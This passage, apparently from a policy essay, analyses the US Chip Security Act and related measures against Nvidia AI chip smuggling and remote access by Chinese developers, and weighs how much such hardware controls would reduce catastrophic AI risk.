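The chip industry disputed whether even this was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

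Foster's account is not conclusive, because he supports the bill and Nvidia never put the statement in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. But in December 2025 the company announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres, which could indicate what country the chips are in. This makes Foster's account more believable, at least for customers who cooperate. The industry calls location checks "untested", which is fair when it comes to smugglers who try to defeat them.

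### Inspections and deadlines

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, who has no legal background, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. The objection is sound, because the calculation for random inspections doesn't hold if the owner can predict them. The Commerce Department could still choose surprise inspections, but the bill doesn't require them.

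The deadlines are also longer. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first security measures, while the later one gives it a year. For stronger measures, the department would have up to two years to complete an assessment and then up to another two to act on it. Rehman notes that these measures might therefore not become compulsory until four years after the Act passed, and that the wording changed from saying the department "shall" require them to saying it "may".

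The June text weakened another duty in the same way. Under the March text, the final rule had to make companies report when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but the June text made this something the rule "may include". A record of every exported chip's location and user is also optional. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could later help countries verify a treaty on AI.

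In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That may be enough to write regulations, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters, but it falls far short of the international system of chip registers and factory inspections that Aarne and Petrie think a treaty would need.

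The June text would require the department to assess how easily people could tamper with or disable possible stronger measures, and to estimate what doing so on a large scale would cost. This could produce evidence that the flexHEG debate lacks. A high estimated cost would be more informative than a designer's confidence, though it wouldn't prove the measures secure.

### Smuggling and remote access

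Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had got its advanced AI chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

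Huang's testimony doesn't show how many chips smugglers have moved, but individual cases can be large. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the law, describes a case in which American prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. Known cases also can't show how many smuggling attempts succeed unnoticed, which we would need to know to bound the risk.

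Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing that there were reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check wouldn't detect this, because each chip would be in the country where its owner had said it was.

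The American government has begun to close this gap. Since 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If that is right, the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. But the rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers really are, which chips can't determine.

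Congress may soon add to these measures. Beijing denounced the plan to put three sets of chip restrictions into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott signalled his support on the day of Huang's testimony (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A senior House Republican released the text of the bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) report that it would require businesses to track their chips and the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. It would also press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, as *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirms. The House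 had not voted on the bill as of 9 December.

### Export control and catastrophic risk

These laws have a different purpose from the controls that flexHEG's designers want. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which passed the Chip Security Act in March. He said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." A law can serve that purpose well and still do little to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

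| Measure | Use for export control | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Reveal that a chip has left its approved country | Help to find secret data centres, but not dangerous work in known ones |
| Inspections and company statements | Show that exported chips are still with their buyers | Could support a treaty if they were random and covered every country |
| Records of chips and users | Help to trace smugglers | Could become part of an international register |
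| Licences for remote access | Limit what Chinese companies can rent | Could keep computing from dangerous users, if data centres can identify them |

For example, suppose AI outside any safety controls has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth of that chance comes from models trained on smuggled chips. Stopping all smuggling would lower the chance to 0.9%, provided the developers of those models didn't find other chips. The remaining risk would come from models trained on legally bought chips, including those in the United States, where several leading developers are based and the June text imposes no requirements.

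Hardware controls could ease or intensify the race between countries. If export controls slow Chinese developers, American companies might use the extra time to make their models safer, but the controls don't require them to. China might also put more effort into making its own chips, which would leave fewer chips that future American controls could cover. An agreement between the two countries would need chips that both trust, and a tracking system that one imposes on the other is a poor way to build that trust.

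Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced AI chips to have a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. The bill might let a government stop a dangerous training run, depending on who could withhold the licence and whether it covered chips in American data centres. It would also create the kind of shutdown power that Nvidia objects to.
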